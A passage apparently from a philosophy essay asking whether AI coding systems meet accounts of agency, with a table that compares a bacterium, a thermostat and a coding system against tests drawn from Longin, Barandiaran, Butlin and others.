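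Longin argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. We can tell them apart from their surroundings, they use computational resources to change things, and they pursue whatever goals their developers programmed into them. But by Longin's own description of the 2009 account, an agent must generate its own norms, and following norms that somebody else supplied is not generating them. He would do better to reject the requirement. A hired killer adopts his employer's goal, and a defender of Davidson could say that the coding system likewise needs only to have the owner's goal among its own states and to act on it in the right way. Barandiaran would answer that the killer can adopt a goal only because he already has concerns of his own, such as money and staying alive. The two sides could agree on everything the coding system does and still disagree about whether an agent needs such concerns.

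The table applies the main tests to the coding system, the thermostat and the bacterium. "Disputed" marks verdicts on which philosophers disagree, and "unclear" marks those that depend on how we interpret the test.

| Test | Bacterium | Thermostat | Coding system |
|---|---|---|---|
| We predict it better by attributing beliefs and goals to it | Disputed | No, its design is enough | Disputed: Semler denies it |
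| Its own beliefs and desires cause what it does | No, on most views | No | Disputed |
| It learned from the later effects of its outputs, as Butlin requires | Unclear: natural selection did most of the work | No | Yes, if its developers trained it on whole tasks |
| It adapts its policy in use when its actions have new effects | Probably not | No | Yes, if it can discover the change |
| It adapts in this way if we include the process that created it | Yes, through natural selection | Yes, through its designers | Yes |
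| Its own activity changes its rules, as Kagan and colleagues require | Unclear | No | Unclear: it depends on whether its notes are part of it |
| It produces and maintains itself | Yes | No | No |
| It is the active source of its dealings with its surroundings | Yes | Disputed | Disputed: more so than a chatbot |
| It has norms of its own | Disputed: Meincke thinks this requires feeling | No | Disputed: Longin accepts programmed goals |
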